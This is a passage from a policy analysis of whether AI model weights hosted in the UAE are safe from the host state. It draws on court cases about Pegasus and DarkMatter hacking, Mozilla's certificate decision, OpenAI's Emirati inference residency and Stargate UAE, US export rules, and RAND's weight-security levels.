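Her lawyers learned of the hacking from two separate sources on 5 August 2020. William Marczak of Citizen Lab had been monitoring the phones of an Emirati activist, whom the judgment calls Mr X, and saw them download data from Pegasus servers. He then found that an internet address belonging to the princess's law firm had also been in contact with those servers. That evening an NSO manager phoned Cherie Blair, a barrister who advised the company, and asked her to warn the law firm that someone might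 have misused NSO's software.

The court wanted an independent expert to check Marczak's work. IntaForensics, the first company it appointed, found no sign of surveillance. After reading Marczak's statement, the company withdrew that conclusion and reported evidence of possible surveillance on five of the six phones. Its replacement, Alastair Beresford, a professor of computer security at Cambridge, also found no trace of Pegasus at first. After studying Marczak's methods and data, he judged the approach sound. A competent examiner who doesn't know what to look for can evidently miss Pegasus, so a clean result from an ordinary security check is weak evidence that no hacking took place.

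McFarlane found that the attackers had hacked the phones of the princess and both lawyers, and had at least tried to hack the other three. Records from the princess's home network showed that 265 megabytes of data had left her phone on one occasion, but nobody could tell what it was. NSO told the court that its investigation "could not make any determinative conclusions" about what had happened, but the company had still ended the customer's contract. Pegasus contracts were worth tens of millions of dollars, and McFarlane reasoned that NSO would not have given one up without a clear basis.

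For the question of who was responsible, he put no reliance on Marczak's opinion, because Marczak actively looks for Emirati abuse of Pegasus and might be too ready to find it. McFarlane reasoned instead from these points:

- NSO sells only to sovereign states. Dubai isn't one, but the UAE is, and the sheikh heads its government.
- Nobody else in the world had a comparable interest in the princess, her staff and her lawyers all at once.
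- The court had already found in 2019 that the sheikh used state forces against his own family, including in the capture of one of his daughters at sea in 2018.

He concluded that agents of the sheikh, Dubai or the UAE had probably carried out the hacking with the sheikh's "express or implied authority." Blair's evidence slightly supported this. She had asked the NSO manager whether the customer was the "big state" or the "little state," and he had said the little one, which she took to mean Dubai.

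This is an inference from motive, like many of Citizen Lab's attributions, but it is stronger than most because many governments might spy on Al Jazeera, while few would care about two lawyers in a London custody case. The sheikh's legal team suggested at different times that Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia or Jordan might be to blame, but offered no evidence for any of these. McFarlane said the suggestions "might have some traction" if the standard were proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the finding might not have held up in a criminal trial.

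When the court published its judgments in October 2021, the sheikh denied knowing of any hacking. He complained that the court had relied on evidence it had not disclosed to him, according to the BBC's *Princess Haya*, and said the matter concerned "State security," as DW's *UK court rules Dubai ruler hacked ex-wife's phone* (2021) reported. The court did withhold Mr X's identity and one of Marczak's detection methods, and it refused to give the sheikh's confidential advisers the raw data from the phones. But I don't find the complaint persuasive, because McFarlane repeatedly invited the sheikh to apply for his own expert witness, whose report everyone could have seen, and he never did.

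The court's finding shows that a senior member of the federal government could probably use a state spying tool against private opponents in Britain, a friendly country, despite the risk of exposure. The court did not decide which agency ran the operation or whether the sheikh gave an explicit order. The finding also does not show how Abu Dhabi's rulers, who chair G42 and MGX, would behave.

NSO had promised to cut off abusive customers. If the court was right, NSO cut off the UAE on 7 December 2020, more than four years after Citizen Lab exposed the attack on Ahmed Mansoor.

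### Loujain Alhathloul's suit against DarkMatter

Loujain Alhathloul, who campaigned against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, is suing DarkMatter and three of its former executives, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, in federal court in Oregon. She accuses them of hacking her iPhone. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, the three men accepted that they had conspired to break US hacking law, but DarkMatter was not a party to that agreement.

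*Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Immergut, August 2025) allowed the main claims to proceed. Immergut had to decide whether an American court could hear the case and whether the conduct Alhathloul described would break the law if it happened. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the opinion's account of Project Raven is mostly Alhathloul's version of events, which DarkMatter has not yet had the chance to contest at trial.

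According to Alhathloul, the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Maryland company, in about 2009 to develop the program. CyberPoint's American licenses allowed it to defend Emirati networks but not to hack people. Around the start of 2016, the UAE moved the program to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that the same American rules did not directly cover. Baier then bought a zero-click exploit for Apple's iMessage from an American company. An Apple update made the exploit less effective in September 2016, and he bought another within about a month. DarkMatter's team built the exploits into a hacking system called Karma.

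Alhathloul says the team used Karma to take messages from her phone during her five-day visit to the United States in late 2017. Emirati police arrested her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia. She says interrogators who tortured her there mentioned details of her private communications.

If she is right about the exploits, DarkMatter bought the hardest part of its phone attacks, much as Pegasus customers do. It still needed engineers who could turn an exploit into a working system and quickly replace the exploit when Apple fixed the flaw.

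According to sworn testimony, the three DarkMatter executives were on temporary assignment to the UAE government's Cyber Intelligence Operations group while they worked on Raven. They kept their DarkMatter email addresses and employee benefits, and Gericke testified that they worked in the same building as before, alongside DarkMatter's other staff. An outsider could not have told from an email address or a desk whether they were working for the company or the state. This is the most useful detail for judging Emirati AI companies, because a review that looked only at G42's ownership and contracts could miss such an arrangement. There is no evidence here that G42 operates this way.

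Immergut had dismissed an earlier version of the suit in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but called the allegations "highly concerning," as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Jurisdiction in Federal Court Over Saudi Activist's Claims Against Alleged Hackers*. Alhathloul then added a claim that the hackers took her data while she was in the United States. In April 2025, a federal appeals court also broadened American courts' jurisdiction over people who take data online.

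Immergut rejected one claim, in which Alhathloul accused the three men of persecution under the Alien Tort Statute. That law lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law, but Immergut declined to recognize this claim because of the foreign policy concerns it raised. She left open whether the act of state doctrine, which stops American courts from declaring a foreign government's official acts invalid, might block the conspiracy claim. The sheikh had raised a similar doctrine in London and lost.

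The defendants asked within days to appeal before trial, and Alhathloul opposed the request, according to filings collected in *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter* (2025) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that helps represent her. DarkMatter Group (2025) filed its answer on 1 October 2025. It acknowledged that Baier held supervisory positions there from about January 2016 to November 2019, but denied every allegation it did not expressly admit. *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*, a page by the Center for Justice and Accountability, which also represents her, lists the case as active.

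To win, Alhathloul must show that her account is more likely true than not. She learned of the alleged hack from Reuters in 2019, and her lawyers say that former employees of the program identified her as a target. A trial could test those employees' accounts in a way that news reports can't.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 after someone used a flaw in its service to send spyware to about 1,400 users. A judge ruled NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury set damages in May 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2025). The jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages after finding that NSO had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud," according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. California law requires clear and convincing evidence for that finding, a standard between the balance of probabilities and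 proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Bloomberg Law calculated that the punitive award was more than 376 times the compensation. In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton reduced it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. According to Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*, she thought courts had seen too few cases of electronic surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious."

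Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. WhatsApp wanted a broad order because NSO had repeatedly found ways around its defenses, Courthouse News reported, and because Pegasus is designed to escape detection. NSO argued that an injunction could put it out of business. Hamilton did not extend the order to Facebook, Instagram or Threads, for lack of evidence of similar harm there. NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

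The UAE was not a defendant, and the verdict did not determine which government attacked which user. Spyware companies rely on the defense that they only supply a tool and their customers are responsible for its use, and the case undermines that defense. The practical risk for a government is losing its supplier. That risk is much smaller for a group that writes its own tools, as Stealth Falcon does.

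The case is also a rough guide to what an AI company could expect from an American court if its model weights were stolen. WhatsApp waited six years for a $4 million award and an injunction on future conduct, and its opponent was a private company that defended itself in court. An injunction would do little for a developer if a foreign government already had its weights.

### A bribe at Twitter

Saudi Arabia obtained private information about its critics from Twitter by paying an employee. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents on the platform in exchange for $300,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026). The Department of Justice called the payments bribes and said he had accessed and monitored users' private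 information, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six of 11 counts, including acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying American officials, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). Prosecutors had to prove those charges beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than applied in any other case here. An appeals court upheld the conviction in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).

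On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's convictions, for falsifying an invoice to obstruct the FBI. He had falsified it at his home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have charged him there rather than in California, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explained. The court ruled only on where the government could try him for the false invoice and did not clear him of spying.

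The case is evidence about Saudi Arabia, not the UAE, but it shows a method that any rich government could use. The $300,000 was less than a third of what Zerodium paid for a set of iPhone exploits in 2015. Abouammo worked with media partners and wasn't a senior engineer, yet he could access private user data, whether or not his job was supposed to allow it.

Leaking details of a few accounts is much easier than stealing a model. An insider can read a phone number off a screen and repeat it in a call, but can't do that with a terabyte of weights. An AI company can also bar nearly all its staff from copying the weights, whereas a social network needs many employees to handle users' accounts. The Saudi success is therefore stronger evidence that some insiders will take money than that one insider could steal a model.

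### ToTok

ToTok was an Emirati app for messages and video calls. Fortune (2019) reported that it became popular partly because the UAE restricted calls on WhatsApp and Skype, and that Google's app store listed more than five million downloads. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government used ToTok to follow its users' conversations and movements. The newspaper cited its own investigation and American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment.

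Apple and Google removed ToTok that month, but neither publicly confirmed the spying. Apple said it had removed the app pending a review, and Google cited "a policy issue," according to The Jakarta Post (2019). The BBC's *Google and Apple remove alleged UAE spy app ToTok* reported that ToTok blamed a "technical issue" and told users the app would soon return. One of the app's creators denied that it was a surveillance tool.

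ToTok was back in Google's store in early January 2020, which suggests that Google had not concluded that the app was spyware. Google removed it again in February (Isenberg, 2020, *Google Again Removes Alleged Espionage App ToTok from Play Store*). An app store can remove a product under its own rules without proving any allegation against it, so the removals add little to the newspaper's evidence.

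The allegation is technically plausible. Security researchers said ToTok's design would allow spying without an exploit or a backdoor, according to DW. An app that carries people's calls and asks for their contacts and location receives most of what a spy would want. If the company's servers can read that data, the government only needs the company to hand it over. The same is true of many ordinary apps, so the design doesn't show that anyone misused the data.

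Who was behind ToTok matters more for the hosting of AI models. Fortune, following the New York Times, named Breej Holding as the publisher and reported a link to DarkMatter. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) says that G42 developed the app. It also says ToTok was never available from Apple, which Apple's statement contradicts, so I would want a better source before treating G42's role as established. Neither G42's role nor the spying allegation is proven, but if both are true, the UAE's main AI company has already used a position of trust to spy for the state. That would be more relevant to hosting than the phone hacking.

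### Mozilla and the power to issue certificates

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. The bank provides a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the key with its digital signature. Each browser accepts certificates from a built-in list of authorities. An authority on the list can also issue an intermediate certificate, which lets another organization sign certificates that browsers will accept.

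In general, any authority that a browser trusts can vouch for any website. An authority in Abu Dhabi could sign a certificate for an American email service, and the browser would accept it. A government that held such a certificate and controlled a dissident's internet provider could divert the dissident's connection to its own computer, which would present the false certificate, read the traffic and pass it on to the real service. The dissident's browser would still show the usual padlock.

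This would be hard to catch because the government could use the false certificate briefly against one person, and nobody else's browser would receive it. Google's Chrome had started requiring authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where a website's owner might notice a false one. Mozilla's Firefox did not yet check those logs.

DarkMatter asked Mozilla in December 2017 to add four certificates to Mozilla's trusted list, two of them under the name "UAE Global Root," according to Ekr, who wrote about the dispute for Mozilla. DarkMatter already had an intermediate certificate from another authority, QuoVadis, as Feisty Duck reported, so browsers were accepting certificates that DarkMatter signed. After Reuters published its investigation of Project Raven in January 2019, Mozilla opened a public debate about whether to refuse the request and withdraw the trust DarkMatter already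 had.

DarkMatter had a reasonable case against exclusion. Wayne Thayer (2019), who was responsible for Mozilla's certificate policy, acknowledged that there was no direct evidence the company had issued a false certificate. Certificate authorities depend on clear rules and audits, and a browser maker that excludes one because of press reports could exclude others for political reasons. Many countries with aggressive spy agencies also have certificate authorities.

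Critics found one technical fault, which was unrelated to spying. Industry rules require each certificate's serial number to contain at least 64 random bits, and DarkMatter's 23 known certificates appeared to have only 63.

EFF argued that DarkMatter had a business interest in breaking encryption and could use the certificates to decrypt traffic it intercepted. Thayer saw "solid arguments on both sides," Arghire reported, but in July 2019 he too decided against DarkMatter because he thought that continuing to trust it posed a significant risk to Firefox's users. Mozilla refused the request and revoked its trust in the intermediate certificates, according to Axios' *Mozilla thwarts alleged spy's bid to guard web security* (2019).

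By then, DarkMatter had renamed its certificate business DigitalTrust, and Thayer recommended refusing any new request from that company too. Mozilla was still willing to let DigitalTrust work under an established authority that kept control of the signing keys.

I think Mozilla made the right decision. Emirati websites could buy certificates from many other companies, so the refusal did the public little harm, while wrongly trusting DarkMatter could have exposed people to arrest. But the decision is not separate evidence that DarkMatter hacked anyone, because Mozilla was reacting largely to press reports, including the Reuters investigation of January 2019.

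### From certificates to model weights

Mozilla did not need to show that DarkMatter had misused its position, because misuse would have been hard to detect and the harm could have been severe. An AI developer deciding where to run its models can reason the same way. Nobody has publicly shown that the UAE stole a model's weights, but that is only weak reassurance because a careful thief would leave little trace.

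The case for caution is stronger for model weights than for web certificates in one respect, because a developer can't disable a stolen model with a software update. Mozilla could use an update to withdraw its trust in DarkMatter, and any false certificates would then stop working in Firefox.

The comparison is weaker on control. DarkMatter would have held the signing keys itself and could have issued a false certificate with its own equipment. A government with a Microsoft data center on its territory doesn't automatically have comparable control. It would have to get past Microsoft's protections or recruit someone who could. That is closer to the arrangement Mozilla was willing to allow, in which DigitalTrust could do business while another company kept the keys. Mozilla's reasoning would apply almost fully if an Emirati company controlled the machines that decrypt the weights, but much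 less if an American company controlled both the machines and the keys and could detect tampering.

Mozilla also gave up almost nothing by turning DarkMatter away, while an AI company that refuses to run models in the UAE gives up money, electricity and customers, so it can reasonably ask for more evidence of danger before refusing. But the company keeps most of the profit from hosting, and other people would bear much of the harm if someone misused a stolen model. OpenAI and Microsoft have a great deal to gain, so their willingness to host models in the UAE is weaker evidence of safety than a similar judgment would be from Mozilla, which was deciding on behalf of Firefox's users and had little to gain from accepting DarkMatter.

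## What AI models and computers are in the UAE, and who controls them

OpenAI runs some of its models on processors inside the UAE for business and university customers, although the giant data center it announced with G42 in 2025 may not be working yet. OpenAI has not said who owns or services those processors. Since July 2026, the United States has let the Emirati government, including its armed forces, buy advanced AI chips without an export license. The US export rule written to control the weights of closed models appears not to have been repealed, but the US government told its officials in 2025 not to enforce it.

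### Stargate UAE

During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and U.S. governments announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 leads the consortium behind the campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reported that the campus at full capacity could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

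Stargate UAE is 1 gigawatt of that campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the visit, said the first 200 megawatts were expected to start in 2026. The 1-gigawatt cluster will cost about $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In return for American chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

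G42 builds the Stargate UAE site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems. Cisco supplies the network and a "zero-trust" security design, in which every machine and user must prove their identity, even when connecting from inside the building. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to a press summary by OODA Loop. Its subsidiary Khazna develops the site, according to the website UAE Preferred.

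If OpenAI and Oracle keep their own staff in the server halls, G42's role could resemble a landlord's, with American companies between the state and the machines. But "operate" could also mean managing the software from the United States while local contractors replace failed parts. A data center's landlord also often controls the power, cooling and outer doors. The partners have not published which arrangement they chose.

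The first 200 megawatts had probably not started operating by the end of October 2026. UAE Preferred had given the third quarter as the target. In September Reuters still described the phase as due in 2026, and in late October Zanon found it unclear how far the work had progressed. G42 and OpenAI would normally announce such an opening, but neither appears to have done so. Their silence is weaker evidence than it would be in peacetime, because Iran has threatened the site, which gives them a reason not to advertise it.

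### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

War with Iran began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the Bahraini center because it had helped supply intelligence to the American military. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones, according to the business publication EnterpriseAM.

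In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that had not been public. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war.

The UAE is revising the plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters anonymously, among them an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the 26-square-kilometer campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering putting some buildings underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming equipment and, probably, blast-resistant concrete and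 extra backup power.

Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review, so it did not rule out a redesign. Two of the sources expected construction of the first phase to continue at the present site with added protection against air attack. The redesign would therefore mainly affect the other 4 gigawatts, although the later parts of Stargate UAE's gigawatt were also not final when the partners announced the project.

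Spreading data centers out protects them from missiles but makes their contents harder to guard. If OpenAI served a model from five sites, it would need trustworthy staff, locked rooms and monitored network links at all five. After a missile strike, the operator might have to let rescue crews and repair contractors into rooms it normally keeps closed. The chips' working memory loses its contents soon after the power fails, but disks keep theirs, so the operator would have to account for every damaged disk.

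### Which models OpenAI runs in the country

OpenAI can run models in the UAE without Stargate UAE. It offers some customers inference residency, a commitment to run the model on processors inside a chosen region. The only available regions are the United States, Europe and the UAE. Customers in Japan, India or Britain can keep their stored data in their own country, but OpenAI doesn't promise them that the model will run there.

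The models available in the UAE changed quickly during 2026, so accounts that name different models are mostly describing different months. At the end of August, OpenAI's often-revised help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2. By the end of October, OpenAI had replaced that entry with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and by late November it was offering the whole GPT-5.6 family.

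In August, the restriction to GPT-5.2 also applied to the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The later versions of the page do not specify which models API customers can run in the UAE.

The offer covers ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organizations, and ChatGPT Edu, for universities. A person in Dubai with an ordinary ChatGPT account may get answers from a model in another country. Some features available to American and European customers are also missing in the UAE, including OpenAI's personal assistants, called "dots." OpenAI promises local processing for dots only in the United States and Europe.

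The list is a minimum, because OpenAI's promise to process certain customers' content in the UAE with certain models doesn't prevent it from loading other models on the same machines. Microsoft separately serves OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from its own Emirati data centers, so some of the weights in the country belong to Anthropic.

With data residency, OpenAI also stores customers' conversations, uploaded files and backups in the UAE, although it may handle logins, billing and some other processing elsewhere. Its promise about where it keeps the data doesn't determine who could access it. A security service with a history of reading people's messages might find an organization's stored conversations more immediately useful than a model.

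### Why the weights have to be there too

Many large models use only some of their weights for each fragment of text they write, but the selection keeps changing, so the computer needs quick access to all of them.

Suppose a model has a terabyte of weights, uses a tenth of them for each fragment of text, and writes 50 fragments a second. Its processors must then read about 5 terabytes of weights a second. Fetching them from Virginia as needed would use a sizable share of a modern undersea cable's capacity for just one conversation, so the operator has to copy the weights to the UAE in advance and keep them in the machines' memory.

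OpenAI tells customers that it runs the model "exclusively in-region." Unless it is breaking that promise, a complete working copy of a GPT-5.6 model is in the UAE whenever an eligible customer there uses it. OpenAI could in principle run a model's early layers in the UAE and the later ones in the United States, so that neither site held a complete copy, but that would break the promise.

That copy isn't necessarily easy to steal, but its protection depends heavily on who controls the machines while they run.

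### Whose processors they are

OpenAI does not say on its help page who owns the processors it uses in the UAE, which building they are in, or who repairs them. The Abu Dhabi government uses the service for a pilot project. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* reported only that the computing takes place on processors "within UAE data centres."

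Stargate UAE is unlikely to have hosted OpenAI's inference residency, at least in the early months, because OpenAI was already offering it in August, when the first phase of Stargate still seemed to be under construction. Microsoft is a plausible supplier because its Emirati data centers already serve OpenAI's models. Oracle and G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, are also possible. OpenAI may use more than one supplier, or it may have installed its own machines in a rented hall.

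The weights could be much more secure under some of these arrangements than others. If Core42 owns the machines, an Emirati official who wanted the weights could approach Core42, which belongs to a group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. OpenAI could still use encryption and tamper detection to limit what Core42's staff could do, but those protections would have to hold against the people who physically control the equipment.

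### Who can buy chips

In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It put the UAE in Country Group A:5, which the United States generally reserves for close allies and partners, according to the National Law Review.

Group A:5 usually gives a country's companies broad access to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It allows exports of military goods, some satellites and other sensitive equipment without individual licenses. For the UAE, the bureau limited that exception to approved recipients and kept a separate license requirement for AI chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can avoid each requirement:

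| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA exception | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Available | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license needed | Available | None specific to the group |
| G42 and Core42 | No license needed | Not available | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
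| MGX | License needed, but the bureau intends to review applications favorably | Not available | Covers semiconductors and servers |
| Other Emirati companies | License needed | Not available | Can apply for approval |

Chips can be shipped without a license only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Khazna is not on the list, so for the partners to avoid a license, an approved company would have to receive and use the chips at Stargate UAE. OpenAI, Oracle, G42 and Core42 all qualify, so the list can't be used to tell which of them will own the machines. Anthropic isn't on the list either, but it can reach Emirati customers through Microsoft, which is on the list.

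G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The rule does not define that term. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, said it was unclear whether they would have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent company or change their shareholders. If they apply instead, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

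The Emirati armed forces no longer need an American license to buy the newest AI chips. They can now buy them directly, without going through G42, which has Microsoft's president on its board. This could make stolen weights easier to use, but the change is smaller than it looks because the United States had already approved sales to G42 in 2025 equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, far more than it takes to run one copy of a model.

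Even with the approval, other American rules still restrict exports for certain purposes and to certain users, according to the law-firm analysis on Mondaq. The bureau also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting American goods. That work can help keep chips away from China or Iran, but it is a poor safeguard against the UAE's own government, which is both a partner in the monitoring and an approved buyer.

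The rule also affects who can work with American technology. Export law treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. The STA exception lets the eight American companies share many kinds of controlled technology with Emirati nationals without individual licenses, if the companies meet its conditions. The exception makes it easier to hire Emiratis for technical jobs, but it doesn't require OpenAI or Microsoft to give them access to model weights.

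### Whether export law covers the weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. The category covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

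The rule would have applied to a site like Stargate UAE. It would have let developers store the most advanced American model weights abroad only under "stringent security conditions," according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Just before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told the bureau's enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The bureau said at the time that it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and later issue a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the bureau had not specifically addressed the status of the control on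 model weights.

An announcement doesn't repeal a regulation. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since decided that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule can count as a rule that the agency must submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains codified and legally in effect" and advised exporters of covered model weights to keep checking their transactions against it. The July 2026 rule on the UAE is consistent with that reading, because in it the bureau acknowledges a worldwide license requirement for chips that it enforces only for some destinations.

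The July rule doesn't mention model weights. The control on closed weights is therefore probably still in the regulations, but there is no sign that the bureau enforces it, and an American company that runs such a model in Abu Dhabi is unlikely to face any objection under it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a GPT-5.6 model would fall under the control, because OpenAI doesn't generally publish how much computation it uses in training, and the exemption for weaker closed models grows as open models improve.

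American policy on Emirati data centers therefore covers chips in much more detail than the software they run. The US government publishes a list of who may receive a processor without a license, but there is no comparable public list of who may own, repair or guard one loaded with OpenAI's weights. The agreement between the two governments may include private conditions on this, and OpenAI has reasons for caution and would probably set its own, but outsiders can't check either.

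### The Emirati state as customer and investor

Many organizations that use OpenAI's models in the UAE belong to the state or have close ties to it. When OpenAI began storing customers' data in the country in November 2025, the users it named included G42, the state fund Mubadala and several universities, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models.

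On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, with the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, looking on:

- The Abu Dhabi government is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can apply, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The pilot already handles food imports, and officials make the final decisions.
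- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, running them on machines in the UAE.
- Mubadala will use them to find investments and assess risks.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to help OpenAI sell to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a similar account, but it relies on the same government press office, so it adds little independent confirmation. Neither the announced terms nor Stanciuc's report identifies the data centers that will be used.

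None of the four agreements is specifically for the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was reportedly preparing for the Emirati government, though the five-year deal with Inception42 is broad enough to include it.

These customers can use the models without access to the machines, but the work will bring Emirati organizations closer to OpenAI. Under the five-year agreement, OpenAI's engineers will work with Inception42's consultants on systems for large Emirati organizations. They will need accounts, technical documents and regular contact with each other. OpenAI can keep all of this well away from its model weights, as long as it doesn't relax that separation when an important customer wants work done quickly.

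Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, told the Emirati state news agency that OpenAI executives and Emirati officials began discussing chips and energy in 2023, before Stargate (WAM, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). He also praised the "trust" between the partners. A company official speaking to a customer's state news agency would almost certainly praise the relationship, so his praise is not evidence about security.

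The state also owns parts of the companies whose models it hosts. Besides its OpenAI shares, MGX has stakes in xAI and Anthropic, and it helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. EnterpriseAM reported that no Gulf investor owns 5% of Anthropic, the stake that would require the company to name the investor in its October filing for a share sale.

### What remains private

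The companies have disclosed enough to show that closed weights are in the UAE, but very little about how they protect them there. The main gaps concern:

- **Contracts.** Neither the operating agreement for Stargate UAE nor OpenAI's contract for the processors behind inference residency appears to be public. They should show who owns the machines, who may enter the server halls, and what happens to the equipment if the partners fall out.
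- **Staffing.** Nobody has published how many people can physically reach the machines, who employs them or who checks their backgrounds. The same person might work for a contractor this year and a government agency the next.
- **Key custody.** Somebody controls the encryption keys that unlock the weights when a machine starts. If OpenAI releases them from the United States only after checking that nobody has tampered with the machine, a stolen disk is of little use. If local staff can release them, an order or a threat to those staff might be enough.
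- **Audit rights.** It is unclear whether OpenAI can inspect every room and record at a site that another company owns, or whether American officials can do so without asking the Emirati government first.

Estonia has handled a similar problem with its own data. It keeps copies of its core government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian permission, according to EnterpriseAM. The UAE has shown interest in a similar arrangement for its own data abroad. OpenAI isn't a state and can't claim an embassy's protection for a server hall, but the American government could ask the UAE to accept a similar limit on entry to sites that hold American model weights. There is no public sign that it has asked.

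If G42 and Core42 apply to keep their access to chips after 6 April 2027, the Commerce Department will review their ability to comply with American rules and their record of doing so. It could ask for the staffing lists, key arrangements and inspection rights at the same time, though the July rule does not require it to ask for them or to publish the answers.

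## How a host state could reach model weights

Hosting an AI model mainly helps a government reach the people and machines at the site. It helps much less with breaking in over a network, because encryption protects most of what the government could intercept. Emirati hackers probably belong in the second most capable of five classes of attacker defined by RAND, an American research organization. Some leading AI companies have publicly committed to stopping attackers one class below that, while others have made no public commitment.

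### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone reach a model's weights. They range from guessing a password or bribing an employee to sending soldiers into a data center, which only a government could realistically do. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, though mostly against other kinds of targets.

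RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and capabilities, with each class able to do everything the classes below it can. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
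| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking institutions | Top state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A handful of operations by the strongest states |

The classes describe operations rather than whole countries. Even the strongest states seldom mount an operation that only SL5 would stop.

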